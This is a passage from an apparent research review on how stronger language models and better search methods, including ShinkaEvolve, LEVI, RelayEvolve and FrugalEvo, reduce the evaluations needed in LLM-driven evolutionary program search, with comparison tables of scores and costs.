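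The widest gap in the experiment is between two models of the same size. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.843 on circle packing at its best setting, and 0.25 on the triangle problem, where Qwen3-8B averaged 0.67. The Qwen3 models ran in a "thinking" mode, in which they reason at length before answering, and this may partly explain the gap. By the paper's totals for the greedy circle-packing runs, Qwen3-8B used nearly six times as much computation per call as Llama. The length of the text can affect computation per call more than model size does. On the distance problem, the 14-billion-parameter model used about a quarter less computation per call than the 8-billion-parameter one on the way to 0.80, so it must have processed much less text. The extra computation for long reasoning is worthwhile when evaluations take a lot of time or money, but a drawback when they take almost none.

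### A newer model from the same product line

If better models reliably reduced the number of evaluations needed, a newer version of a model should beat its predecessor after the same number of evaluations. *TurboEvolve* can be used to check this because it includes runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, two generations of Google's Flash line. Each model ran five times on each of eight tasks, under both OpenEvolve and the new TurboEvolve system. Runs on the five mathematical tasks stopped at about 800 evaluated programs, and runs on the other three stopped at about 100. In those three tasks, the goal is to write faster code for operations on a graphics processor, and programs are scored by their speed-up over a reference version.

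| Task | Better score | OpenEvolve, 2.5 Flash | OpenEvolve, 3 Flash | TurboEvolve, 2.5 Flash | TurboEvolve, 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.51162 | 1.50938 | 1.50997 | 1.50951 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.90251 | 0.88950 | 0.91688 | 0.89913 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.36277 | 0.37678 | 0.35363 | 0.33055 |
| Packing 26 circles | higher | 2.63129 | 2.63521 | 2.63585 | 2.63478 |
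| Erdős overlap problem | lower | 0.40553 | 0.38866 | 0.38096 | 0.38093 |
| Matrix multiplication code | higher | 2.28507 | 2.55034 | 3.47069 | 3.02228 |
| 3D convolution code | higher | 2.32806 | 1.87863 | 2.25582 | 2.88576 |
| 2D convolution code | higher | 1.47913 | 1.41343 | 1.74888 | 2.09174 |

Each model wins four of the eight tasks under OpenEvolve, while the newer model wins five and loses three under TurboEvolve. That gives the newer model nine wins in 16 comparisons, and if each comparison were a coin flip, it would win at least that many about 40 percent of the time. The winner changes with the search method on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, the newer model wins the first autocorrelation inequality and the Erdős problem under both methods, and the older model wins the second autocorrelation inequality.

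Some of these differences are probably noise. On the uncertainty inequality, the older model leads by 0.014 under OpenEvolve. In related tests on the same task, OpenEvolve's runs with the newer model had a standard deviation of about 0.018, so five runs are too few to tell which model is better. Under TurboEvolve, the newer model leads by 0.023 with a standard deviation of only 0.003, so its advantage there looks much more likely to be real. The TurboEvolve scores on the three coding tasks need more caution because, unlike the mathematical scores, they match the paper's separate list of the *best* results over five runs.

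Scores after a fixed number of evaluations can also hide differences in how quickly models reached them. On the Erdős problem, TurboEvolve reached 0.38096 with the older Gemini model, 0.38093 with the newer one and 0.38095 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model, each after about 800 programs. These gaps are smaller than the usual variation between runs. The table is therefore weak evidence against the claim that changing the model reduces the number of evaluations needed to reach a target score. It is better evidence that replacing a model with its successor doesn't reliably improve the result for a given number of evaluations.

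### Nine models with 20 evaluations each

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine models improve a *harness*, the software around a language model that gives it tools and manages what it reads. Each evaluation is a substantial job in which a fixed model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, uses the harness for web research, office work and general computer tasks. The model under test reads records of failed tasks, edits the harness code and requests a new evaluation. All nine models start from the same minimal harness and have the same tools, and none may exceed 20 iterations, 1,000 steps or 48 hours.

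One evaluation covers 160 tasks. The 32 general tasks run three times each and the others once, for a total of 224 runs of up to an hour each. The final harness then runs on 448 tasks that the engineer has never seen.

Huang and colleagues report the result on the unseen tasks and a second score from the 160 practice tasks. The second score averages the best score reached so far over all 20 iterations. If two engineers end at the same level, the one that got there earlier has the higher average, so this score is closer to a measure of search efficiency.

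| Model | Final score on unseen tasks | Average best score so far |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.3 | 50.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 43.5 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 41.5 | 49.3 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 41.4 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39.4 | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.1 | 45.4 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 38.7 | 43.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 35.9 | 36.2 |

The starting harness scored 29.7 on the unseen tasks, so every engineer improved it. A combination of harnesses built by human specialists scored 47.5, slightly above the best model. The two columns rank the nine models identically except for the order of the top three. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best final score but a lower average during the search than Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. Huang and colleagues think those two models found good designs early and then often damaged them with later edits. If so, a researcher paying for each evaluation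 could have stopped those two searches sooner.

Each model had only one run, so the half-point gap between first and second place means little. The ten-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemma-4-31B is harder to attribute to chance. Huang and colleagues repeated one comparison, between GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max, with two other models working inside the harness. GLM-5.2 came out ahead on both scores each time, as it had in the main experiment.

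The number of iterations used doesn't explain the ranking. Kimi K2.7 Code used all 20 and came eighth, while Qwen3.7-Max stopped after 15 and came fourth. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max, the two models with repeat runs, also ran with smaller budgets of 10 and 15 iterations, and both did better as the budget grew. GLM-5.2's average rose steeply up to 15 iterations and then levelled off, while Qwen3.7-Max improved steadily.

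The choice of engineer mattered much more for web research than for office tasks. On web research, the final scores ranged from 24.2 to 46.5, compared with 11.7 for the starting harness. On office tasks, they ranged only from 37.8 to 41.7, and the starting harness already scored 38.4. Huang and colleagues suggest that the engineers could easily supply missing tools for browsing the web but struggled to discover the specialised procedures that office work needs. This dependence on the task is the best-replicated result among these comparisons. The model's effect also differed between the autocorrelation and Nikodym problems, between circle packing and the distance problem, and across the eight tasks in *TurboEvolve*. By contrast, the twofold saving on the autocorrelation inequality was measured on only one task.

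The engineers differed far more in price than in score. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol cost over 500 dollars in model calls. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max each cost less than 40 dollars, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than one dollar. These figures exclude the evaluations, which come to 4,480 task runs at 20 iterations.

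## Why general ability only partly predicts search efficiency

Benchmarks mostly measure how well a model answers a question from scratch. In most calls during a search, the model has to improve a candidate that already scores well. A model can be better at one of these tasks than the other, which may help explain why a stronger model halved the number of evaluations on some search problems and did not reduce it on others.

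### Fifteen models with one search method

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 language models through the same search on eight tasks, two from each of four families. In route-finding, the model writes a tour of 30 or 60 cities, and shorter tours score higher. In prompt-writing, it writes an instruction for another model to summarise dialogues or simplify text. In equation discovery, it proposes formulas for the motion of an oscillator. In bin packing, it writes a short function that assigns each arriving item to a bin.

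On a given task, every model started from the same set of candidates. In each of 30 generations, the search picked parents from the best fifth of its stored candidates, showed them to the model with their scores, and collected 10 proposals, one per call. A run's final score is therefore the score it reached with a fixed budget of about 300 proposals. Two repeats of every pairing of model and task produced about 72,000 candidates.

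Zhang and colleagues compared these final scores with three other measures. *Zero-shot performance* is the best score among 12 answers that the model writes without seeing any earlier candidates (best-of-N with N = 12). The *breakthrough rate* is the share of generations in which the search beats its best score so far. The *local refinement rate* is a type of hit rate, the share of valid proposals that score higher than the parents in their prompt.

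Zero-shot performance predicts final performance well when both are averaged over all the tasks. The five models with the lowest zero-shot averages also had the five lowest final averages, in the same order, and the correlation between the published zero-shot and final averages of all 15 models is about 0.88. The main exception is Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, which ranked seventh on zero-shot performance but finished first, with 81.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-4o, which had the best zero-shot average, finished with 77.4.

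The prediction is much less reliable for a single task, the case that matters to a researcher with one problem. On the 60-city route, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model had similar zero-shot scores. Gemini then kept finding shorter tours, while the Mistral model kept producing new tours that were no better.

Zhang and colleagues fitted regressions to 119 combinations of model and task to find out what else predicted final scores. Each coefficient in the table is the change in final score, in standard deviations, when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed. R² is the share of the variation in final scores that the predictors account for. Parent–child distance measures how much a proposal differs from its parents.

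| Predictors in the regression | Zero-shot performance | Parent–child distance | Local refinement rate | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot only | 0.322 | – | – | 0.103 |
| Zero-shot and distance | 0.233 | −0.329 | – | 0.204 |
| All three | 0.144 (not significant) | −0.024 (not significant) | 0.528 | 0.367 |

Adding the refinement rate raises R² from 0.204 to 0.367 and shrinks the zero-shot coefficient until it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that general ability helps a search largely by making successful refinements more frequent. Adding the breakthrough rate instead gives a similar but weaker result: its coefficient is 0.389, and R² is 0.246.

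Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. All runs on a task start from the same candidates, and the best score can rise only through breakthroughs, so a run with more breakthroughs will tend to finish higher. The refinement rate is less circular, because a proposal can beat its parents without beating the best candidate so far. But it still comes from the same run as the final score, so a researcher can't use it to choose a model in advance.

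A short pilot run could estimate how often a model's proposals improve on their parents, but evaluations are often too expensive to run many of them. If a laboratory runs 20 experiments and 4 improve on their parents, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is about 6 to 44 percent, which is too wide to separate most models.

The zero-shot measure is also too coarse to distinguish between some models on some tasks. On bin packing, eight of the 15 models had the same zero-shot average of 31.5, probably because the prompt includes a standard packing rule and they returned something equivalent. Their final averages ranged from 48.5 to 92.0, and their identical zero-shot scores could not predict which of them would do best. A finer measure of general ability might account for more of the variation.

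Chance also adds to the unexplained variation, since each combination had only two runs. The models are from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and newer ones may differ less in how reliably they refine a candidate. The regressions show only correlations, and a model that refines well may have other qualities that help it, such as making fewer errors in long outputs.

### Why novelty alone did not help

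Models that produced more unusual candidates did not do better, even though random variety keeps the search from getting stuck in a conventional evolutionary algorithm. Zhang and colleagues measured a candidate's novelty as its distance from the most similar earlier one. For two tours, for example, the distance depends on how many city-to-city links they share. Average novelty had a coefficient of −0.027 and first-generation novelty had one of −0.042, neither distinguishable from zero.

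In the regression table, a larger distance between parent and child is associated with a worse final score, but the effect almost vanishes once the refinement rate is included. Large changes seem to hurt the final score because they produce improvements less often. For example, a model that reorders a whole tour usually loses the good stretches along with the bad ones.

Novelty helped when the search was already concentrated. Zhang and colleagues measured how widely each generation's candidates were spread and tested whether the effect of novelty depended on that spread. At an average spread, one standard deviation more novelty went with a rise of 0.07 standard deviations in the chance of a breakthrough. In the same regression, the rise is 0.16 when the spread is one standard deviation below average, and the effect is slightly negative when the spread is one standard deviation above. These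 effects are small, but they fit the idea that an unusual proposal is most useful when it varies something that already works.

This may not carry over to searches that evolve whole programs. In the circle-packing runs by Xing and colleagues, a single switch to a numerical optimiser was decisive. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Relay, Don't Route*, ran 60 program searches of 100 generations each and counted a median of only seven breakthroughs per run. They describe progress as a few discrete jumps, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that their best runs made frequent small gains. A model that refines reliably but never changes its approach could do well at route-finding and still miss the switch to an optimiser in circle packing.

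### Whether a weaker model helps in a mixture

To test more than correlation, Zhang and colleagues also paired a good refiner with a poor one of similar zero-shot performance and gave the poor one a growing share of the proposals. On the 60-city route, the good refiner was Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model and the poor one was its 7-billion-parameter model. On bin packing, the poor refiner was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. As the poor refiner's share grew, final scores fell steeply and steadily on both tasks, and less consistently on a summarisation task.

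This seems to conflict with Georgiev and colleagues' finding that mixing in cheaper models sometimes helped AlphaEvolve. They suggest that a weaker model's proposals are worse on average but different, and so add variety. *MadEvolve* (2026), a paper on a similar system for cosmology, reports that AlphaEvolve takes about 80 percent of its proposals from the cheaper Flash model and 20 percent from Pro.

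Both results are possible when the expected total is a sum over stages. The search from the earlier section has hit rates of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.002 and an expected total of 525 evaluations. Suppose a weaker model with half the hit rate at every stage makes 20 percent of the proposals. The hit rate at each stage falls to 90 percent of its former value, and the total rises to 583. If the weaker model instead has a hit rate of 0.01 on the last stage, because it favours the approach that works there, the total falls to about 306. A weaker model can therefore save evaluations if it is better at the stage where the stronger model needs the most evaluations.

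It is less clear whether real mixtures work this way. *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) tested mixtures in Core War, a game where small programs fight in a simulated computer memory. The goal was to produce a varied collection of good programs. The study divided about 250 model calls per round among four different models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and compared this mixed group with four copies of one model and with one model working alone. The mixed group filled 80.6 percent of the possible categories of behaviour, compared with 59.0 percent for the same-model groups and 63.0 percent for single models.

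The evidence that mixing models improved the best program is weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the four, produced programs that beat or tied 85.0 percent of human-written opponents when it worked in the mixed group and 82.5 percent when it worked with copies of itself. With standard deviations of around 10 points, that difference doesn't show that Sonnet benefited from weaker partners. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, clearly benefited from stronger partners, rising from 53.8 to 70.0 percent.

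A mixture of models can also do better because it makes more attempts. Luo and colleagues compared a strong model, Qwen-3.5-Plus, with a mixture that randomly used either that model or the cheaper Qwen-3.5-Flash in each generation. At equal spending, the mixture had the higher average on all four tasks. But 200 cheap calls cost less than half as much as 100 strong ones, so a budget for 100 strong calls buys at least 160 calls split evenly between the two models, which gave the mixture at least 60 percent more evaluations. Most of its leads were also smaller than the variation between runs, with three runs per setting.

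The type of task explains little of the disagreement, since the model also writes code for bin packing and the weaker refiner hurt results there too. The design of the comparisons explains more. Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked a second model that was bad at refining and kept the number of calls fixed, so they tested poor refinement more than variety. Georgiev and colleagues give no figures for their mixed runs and don't say whether they kept the number of calls or the cost equal. If they kept the cost equal, extra attempts could account for the result.

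Variety is still a plausible cause. An experiment could isolate its effect by fixing the number of evaluations and adding either a weak refiner or an equally good one from another family. Until someone runs that experiment, a researcher who pays mainly for evaluations has little reason to give some of them to a weaker model, except perhaps when the search has stalled.

### When in a run a strong model earns its price

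Two models can also split a budget by time, with one starting the search and the other finishing it. Luo and colleagues first measured when progress occurs during a run, using ten runs of each Qwen model on each of three tasks. The first 20 of 100 generations accounted for 76 percent of the cheap model's total improvement and 79 percent of the strong model's. Over those 20 generations, the cheap model improved 82, 101 and 83 percent as much as the strong one on the three tasks. The strong model's early advantage is therefore small for its price.

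Their system, RelayEvolve, starts with the cheap model. It runs several searches in short blocks, repeatedly choosing whether to extend one or start another. When new blocks stop adding much, it selects a small set of good candidates that differ from one another, and the strong model continues from them. By default, the system reserves 85 percent of the money for the strong model.

Luo and colleagues set budgets at 50, 75 and 100 percent of the cost of a 100-generation run with the strong model, and capped runs at 200 generations. The baselines included each model alone, the random mixture, a switch at a fixed point, a rule that favours whichever model has recently produced larger improvements, and LEVI, a system that assigns different kinds of edit to different models. RelayEvolve had the best average in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and budget. The table shows some of the averages at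 the full budget. Higher is better on every task.

| Task | Cheap model only | Strong model only | Random mixture | RelayEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles in a square | 2.321 | 2.445 | 2.456 | 2.536 |
| Circles in a rectangle | 2.265 | 2.347 | 2.357 | 2.362 |
| Transaction scheduling | 3,874 | 3,722 | 3,818 | 3,943 |
| Placing models on processors | 26.244 | 26.104 | 26.202 | 26.248 |

On circle packing in a square, starting with the strong model and finishing with the cheap one did substantially worse than the reverse order. But all the averages on this problem are below 2.541, the sum of the radii in a simple grid with one extra circle. They therefore show how to make early progress cheaply, but give little evidence about which model is better near the record.

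RelayEvolve saves money on model calls, but Luo and colleagues don't show that it reduces the number of evaluations. If the cheap phase uses its full 15 percent of the budget, it makes at least 60 calls. The strong model then makes about 85 more, for a total of roughly 145 or more, compared with about 100 when the strong model is used alone.

The baselines provide better evidence about evaluations. On both packing tasks, the strong model at half budget, after about 50 generations, had a higher average than the cheap model after 200. This suggests that using the strong model throughout saves many evaluations, although the cheap model's three runs vary too much to estimate the saving reliably. On the other two tasks, the cheap model finished ahead, but it had at least twice as many evaluations.

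*FrugalEvo* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between models by type of task instead of by time. An expensive model proposes several strategies in one call, each with a plan for changing the current best program. A cheap model writes one trial version of each, and the system ranks the strategies by how those versions score. The cheap model then works through the strategies in that order, using the results of failed attempts to revise its code. The two pairings were GPT-5.6 Terra with GPT-5.6 Luna, which costs a tenth as much per token, and GLM-5.3 with its Flash version.

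Each run with the GPT pair had 2 dollars for model calls on mathematical tasks and 1 dollar on other tasks. Runs with the GLM pair had half as much. Four existing systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, had the same budgets but used only the expensive model. On the task of packing 26 circles, FrugalEvo reached an average sum of radii of 2.63599 with the GPT pair, compared with 2.63542 for the best baseline. With the GLM pair, it averaged 2.63542, compared with 2.61808. Its best GLM run cost 55 cents, while two systems that coordinate several agents cost about 50 dollars on average to reach similar sums.

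Chen and colleagues also ran FrugalEvo with a single model in both roles. On a signal-filtering task, Terra alone averaged 0.685, Luna alone 0.749 and the pair 0.778. About two-thirds of the pair's gain over Terra alone therefore came from switching both roles to Luna, the cheaper model, which could make many more attempts for the same money. The rest came from using Terra to set the strategy. On circle packing, Luna alone also averaged higher than Terra alone, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

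These savings are also in model spending. Chen and colleagues report a lower cost per iteration but don't report the number of evaluations, and a fixed budget normally pays for more iterations when each one is cheaper. Luna can make about ten attempts for the price of one attempt of similar length by Terra, and each attempt needs its own evaluation. Chen and colleagues also say that their method doesn't readily extend to fields such as biology, where testing a candidate may require laboratory work.

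The same problem arises with a single model. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility*, by a separate group (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested three search methods on the signal-filtering task, each with the same model and a one-dollar budget. One dollar paid for 53 iterations with one method, 60 with another and 80 with the third, because their prompts and answers differed in length.

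## Savings that come from the search method

The best-known evidence that automated discovery needs fewer evaluations comes from three systems. FunSearch used millions of samples from its model, AlphaEvolve used thousands, and ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing with about 150 evaluations. Models improved greatly between FunSearch in 2023 and the other two in 2025, but the search methods also changed. Stronger models may therefore not explain the whole drop, since a better search method can save evaluations with the same model.

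### From millions of samples to 150 evaluations

In the table that Novikov and colleagues compiled to compare FunSearch with AlphaEvolve, these entries bear most directly on the number of samples:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | State-of-the-art, with a benefit |
| Code that the model writes | One function of up to 10 or 20 lines | Whole files |
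| Evaluation | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours on many processors |
| Prompt | Little besides earlier programs | Much richer context |

Any of the last three changes could reduce the number of evaluations with the same model. Rewriting a whole file can skip several stages of the search at once, and longer evaluations let each program do more of the searching. *Operator Packages, Proposer Strength, and Construction-Family Plateaus in Office-Scale Verified Search* (Ono Filho, 2026) criticizes published systems in general for changing the model and the method together.

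The drop in evaluations from AlphaEvolve to ShinkaEvolve is even harder to interpret. The figure of "thousands" describes AlphaEvolve in general. For circle packing, which both systems attempted, AlphaEvolve's developers report only the final sum, and *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* describes the budget behind it as unknown but probably high. So nobody outside Google DeepMind can calculate how many times fewer evaluations ShinkaEvolve used on that problem. FunSearch's millions of evaluations were for other problems, such as the point sets in an eight-dimensional grid.

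The three counts also measure different things. The FunSearch and AlphaEvolve figures count samples from a model, while the ShinkaEvolve figure counts evaluated programs. ShinkaEvolve's 150 comes from one showcased run, and its developers gave no success rate like the one FunSearch's developers disclosed.

ShinkaEvolve's prompt for circle packing includes the best known sum, recommends larger circles near the centre and names a suitable SciPy optimiser. *Simple Baselines* tested ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt and three times with one that contained little expert knowledge. All three runs with the hints found the record packing, compared with one of the three without them. This suggests that part of ShinkaEvolve's low evaluation count comes from the prompt, but six runs are too few to be sure. If the hints made no difference, four successes in six runs would include all three runs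 with the hints one time in five.

### Three parts of ShinkaEvolve

On circle packing, ShinkaEvolve's sum of radii was 2.63598, about 0.005 percent higher than AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. The more important claim is that ShinkaEvolve used few evaluations. Lange and colleagues attribute this to three parts of the method, which they tested separately on the same problem.

One part of the search method is the rule for choosing which parent program to edit, which favours programs that score above the median and have few children. Lange and colleagues compared this weighted rule with hill climbing, which always edits the best program, and with a version that always edits the initial program and ignores earlier results. The weighted rule kept improving, hill climbing improved quickly and then stalled, and the version that ignored earlier results did worst. A laboratory that can run only a few dozen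 evaluations might still do better with hill climbing because of its early lead.

The novelty filter gave a large improvement, and asking a second language model to judge novelty added little. The filter runs before evaluation, so a duplicate requires only a model call and a quick comparison. The duplicate filter in Ono Filho's system compares the constructions that programs produce, so it can run only after the evaluator. In a typical run of 120 evaluations, 20 to 30 go to candidates that this filter then discards.

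The third part decides which language model to call next. After each proposal, ShinkaEvolve calculates a reward of

exp(max(r − b, 0)) − 1,

where r is the new program's score and b is the higher of the parent's score and the initial program's score. A failed attempt earns zero, however bad it is. A single gain of 1 earns 1.72, while two gains of 0.5 earn 1.30 together, so the rule favours models that occasionally make large improvements. It also gives extra calls to models that it has rarely tried.

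The evidence for this last part is mixed. Lange and colleagues describe the gain over an equal division of calls as significant in their text but slight in a figure caption. They also compare the mixture with GPT-5-nano alone, but that comparison changes the models as well as the method.

Xing and colleagues compared search methods while holding the model fixed. On circle packing with Qwen3-8B, ShinkaEvolve reached 99 percent of the best published result in about a fifth as many calls as the greedy method, a form of hill climbing. The hints in ShinkaEvolve's prompt may explain some of that saving. After 512 calls, the two methods had almost identical average scores.

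### LEVI's diverse start

Tanveer (2026) argues in *LEVI* that better search methods can substitute for larger models. Most systems begin with one program and use much of their early budget on variations of it. LEVI instead prompts a model for several starting programs, one at a time. Each prompt includes the earlier attempts and any error messages, with an instruction to write something structurally different. LEVI keeps even weak programs if they are distinctive, and a small model then writes variants of them.

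The system sorts programs by features such as length, number of loops and results on particular test cases. These features define a set of cells, 50 in the main experiments, and each cell keeps only its best program. A near-copy falls into an occupied cell, and the system discards it unless it scores higher than the program already there. This prevents one family of programs from filling the archive, but the system still has to evaluate every copy.

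A small model makes about 90 percent of later edits, each a single targeted change to a good program. Periodically, a larger model receives the best programs from several well-separated groups of cells and must propose a program that belongs to none of their families.

LEVI can also reduce the number of test cases in each evaluation. When there are many, it runs its starting candidates on all of them and then selects a subset, one case at a time. It favours cases where the candidates' scores are clearly separated and follow the same order as on the full set, and it penalises cases that duplicate others. A search can use this subset because it mainly depends on which of two candidates is better. On four prompt-writing tasks, LEVI averaged 62.0 points with 2,191 test-case runs per task, while GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser, averaged 61.3 with 4,985.

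Tanveer compared LEVI, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA using the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 750 successful evaluations, with three runs each. On a task about scheduling work on cheap but interruptible cloud computers, LEVI nearly reached its best score after about 50 evaluations, while OpenEvolve needed more than 600, about 12 times as many, to get close to that score. On a database task about ordering transactions to reduce conflicts, LEVI passed every other system's final score within about 50 evaluations. The claim that LEVI needs up to 15 times fewer evaluations comes from this result.

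The factor of 15 is 750 divided by 50, but it overstates the saving because the other systems levelled off before evaluation 750. If the best of them first reached its final score at evaluation 300, for example, the saving would be sixfold, which is still large for a change of method alone.

Much of the saving seems to come from starting with a diverse set of programs. Without them, LEVI's final score fell from 68.3 to 62.8 on the database task, where OpenEvolve finished at 59.9 in the main comparison. On the cloud task, removing them lowered the score from 50.2 to 42.3, and the search made almost no progress after evaluation 100.

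Tanveer also reports that LEVI beat the best published results on six of seven computer-systems tasks. It spent $4.50 on most of them, while the published runs used GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro and cost 3.3 to 6.7 times as much. Much of that difference comes from cheap model calls. Tanveer acknowledges that the approach can need more evaluations, which makes it less attractive when each evaluation takes hours.

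A single independent researcher developed LEVI, so others need to confirm its matched-model result. RelayEvolve usually beat LEVI in tests by Luo and colleagues, but those tests used other models and compared systems at equal spending, so they neither confirm nor contradict the 15-fold figure.

### Several lineages instead of one

A search divides its budget between depth (refining one line of programs for longer) and breadth (trying more lines). In the experiments by Xing and colleagues, many different divisions worked about equally well on circle packing, as long as the search was fairly deep. The distance problem needed a balance of the two. Their explanation is that each problem has one good family of programs, and the model's first attempts belong to it more often on some problems than on others. If one line in four enters the good family, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one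 of ten lines will.

The BaSE allocator keeps ten lineages and selects which one to extend after each result. It gives most calls to the lineages that have scored well but still tests the others occasionally. One version chooses by Thompson sampling. The model, the prompt and the evaluator stay the same.

On the distance problem with Qwen3-8B, the greedy method needed 485 calls to reach 95 percent of the best published result. Dividing calls at random among ten lineages reduced this to 132, and two versions of BaSE reduced it further, to 92 and 106. Most of the saving therefore came from having several lineages, and a smaller part from choosing among them well.

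Xing and colleagues' main result is that BaSE raised the average score by 12.3 percent over the strongest systems of the ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve type, across eight combinations of model and task. That figure uses the best version of BaSE for each combination. Thompson sampling alone gives a rise of 10.9 percent, and random division among ten lineages gives 4.5 percent. About four-fifths of the total gain comes from Llama-3.1-8B, which started with the lowest scores. Qwen3-14B, the largest model tested, gained less than half a percent on both tasks, where it was already close to the best published results.

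The best division also depends on the total budget, as does the ranking of search methods. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, tested OpenEvolve and two newer systems, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks. Every system used GPT-5 mini and had 40 runs of 200 proposals per task. From these runs, the researchers calculated the expected best score for any smaller number of runs or proposals.

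On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud regions, EvoX had the lowest expected score from a single run, at 1.19, and AdaEvolve had the highest, at 1.50. When each system kept the best of its 40 runs, EvoX led by 1.82 to 1.59. A method whose results vary widely gains more from repeated runs, so it can come out ahead over many runs even if its expected score from a single run is lower.

The best number of proposals per run varied as well. With a tenth of the full budget on a task about placing models on processors, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 proposals and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. The method that does best in a published comparison at one budget can therefore be the wrong choice at another. A laboratory that can run only one search should compare methods by their expected single-run scores, but estimating those reliably takes many runs.

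### When simple sampling is enough

If elaborate methods save many evaluations, they should clearly beat very simple ones. *Simple Baselines* compares ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems, with $20 of model calls per problem. One is best-of-N. The other is sequential sampling, in which the model writes a batch of programs, sees a random selection of those that ran without errors, and writes the next batch. Neither method favours high-scoring programs during the search.

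Best-of-N matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. On circle packing, best-of-N reached 2.632 and sequential sampling reached 2.63590, a little above AlphaEvolve's result. However, ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem. It also divided its calls among three Gemini 2.5 models, while the simple methods used only the most capable one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the search method.

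A second comparison in the paper fixed the number of programs at 50 for each of ten programming-contest problems. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the problems. The paper suggests that ShinkaEvolve's small edits, which often change only part of a file, may be inefficient in such a short search.

Changing the mathematical formulation sometimes mattered more than changing the search method. On the uncertainty inequality, where lower scores are better, AlphaEvolve and all the methods in the comparison improved the earlier bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. A person then rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions and make it easier to optimise. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly 20 times as large.

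Comparisons like these also depend on how the budget is measured. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) argues for comparing methods at equal token use, because some use more tokens per proposal than others. This basis suits circle packing better than laboratory work.

Feedback helps much more when the evaluator contains facts that the model can't know beforehand. In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) gave a model 8 or 12 evaluations to improve a set of instructions or a short program. In one version it always edited the original, and in the other it edited the best candidate so far. Most of the tasks had hidden rules, such as the exact names of categories, which the model could learn only from its failures. Across seven tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, editing the best candidate instead of the original raised accuracy on unseen cases by an average of 0.238.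 The gain was similar with Claude Haiku 5.5.

Yang and Shi acknowledge that their tasks favour methods that accumulate information. The problems in *Simple Baselines* are at the other extreme, where a model that already knows good numerical methods can write a strong program at the first attempt. Laboratory problems with unrecorded impurities or unknown interactions are probably closer to Yang and Shi's tasks. Guided search also did better in an experiment on training a small language model in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026). GPT-5 proposed changes in batches of 80, and the search that used earlier results outperformed best-of-N from the second batch onward with the same number of samples.

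### Whether the savings add up

If a better method and a stronger model each reduce the number of evaluations, using both may save more than either one alone. Suppose a weak model with a simple method needs 1,000 evaluations to reach a target, a stronger model reduces this to 500, and a better method reduces it to 250. If the two savings multiply, the combination needs 125. If both improvements save evaluations in the same way, for example by getting the search to try a numerical optimiser early, the combination would still need about 250. It could need fewer than 125 if the stronger model makes better use of the results the method stores.

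Ono Filho's experiments suggest overlap. Ono Filho tested three additions to a simple search: a notebook in which the model summarises what has worked and failed, a sentence naming the main obstacle, and a ban on repeating earlier constructions. Each run used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and 120 evaluations. Across nine problems, the simple search closed an average of 0.439 of the gap between the starting score and the record, compared with 0.635 when all three additions were used. The median gain was only 0.045, so a few problems account for most of the improvement, and the statistical evidence is borderline.

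With Claude Opus 5, the additions made almost no difference. Final scores differed by at most 0.001 on one of the three problems tested and not at all on the other two. On the problem where scores differed, Ono Filho estimates that Claude reached a higher score than the Qwen model with roughly a twentieth of the evaluations. That would be a far larger saving than the twofold one Georgiev and colleagues measured, but it comes from single runs on one problem, and the two models partly worked at different levels of numerical detail. Ono Filho's paper has not been peer reviewed.

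Comparing final scores can also miss a saving when the scores are near the maximum. On the distance problem, Claude produced its best construction in the first batch, before it had seen any results, so no search method could have improved the outcome. The small gains that Xing and colleagues found for Qwen3-14B are hard to interpret for the same reason.

The savings from a stronger model and from a better search method sometimes seem to reinforce each other. In the distance-problem runs by Xing and colleagues, switching from the greedy method to ShinkaEvolve cut the calls needed to reach a score of 0.80 about threefold with Qwen3-8B and more than sevenfold with Qwen3-14B. If the effects of model and method simply multiplied, both models would have gained by the same factor. The pattern is uncertain because each count comes from only ten runs, and with ShinkaEvolve the larger model needed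 more calls than the smaller one to reach the higher circle-packing target.

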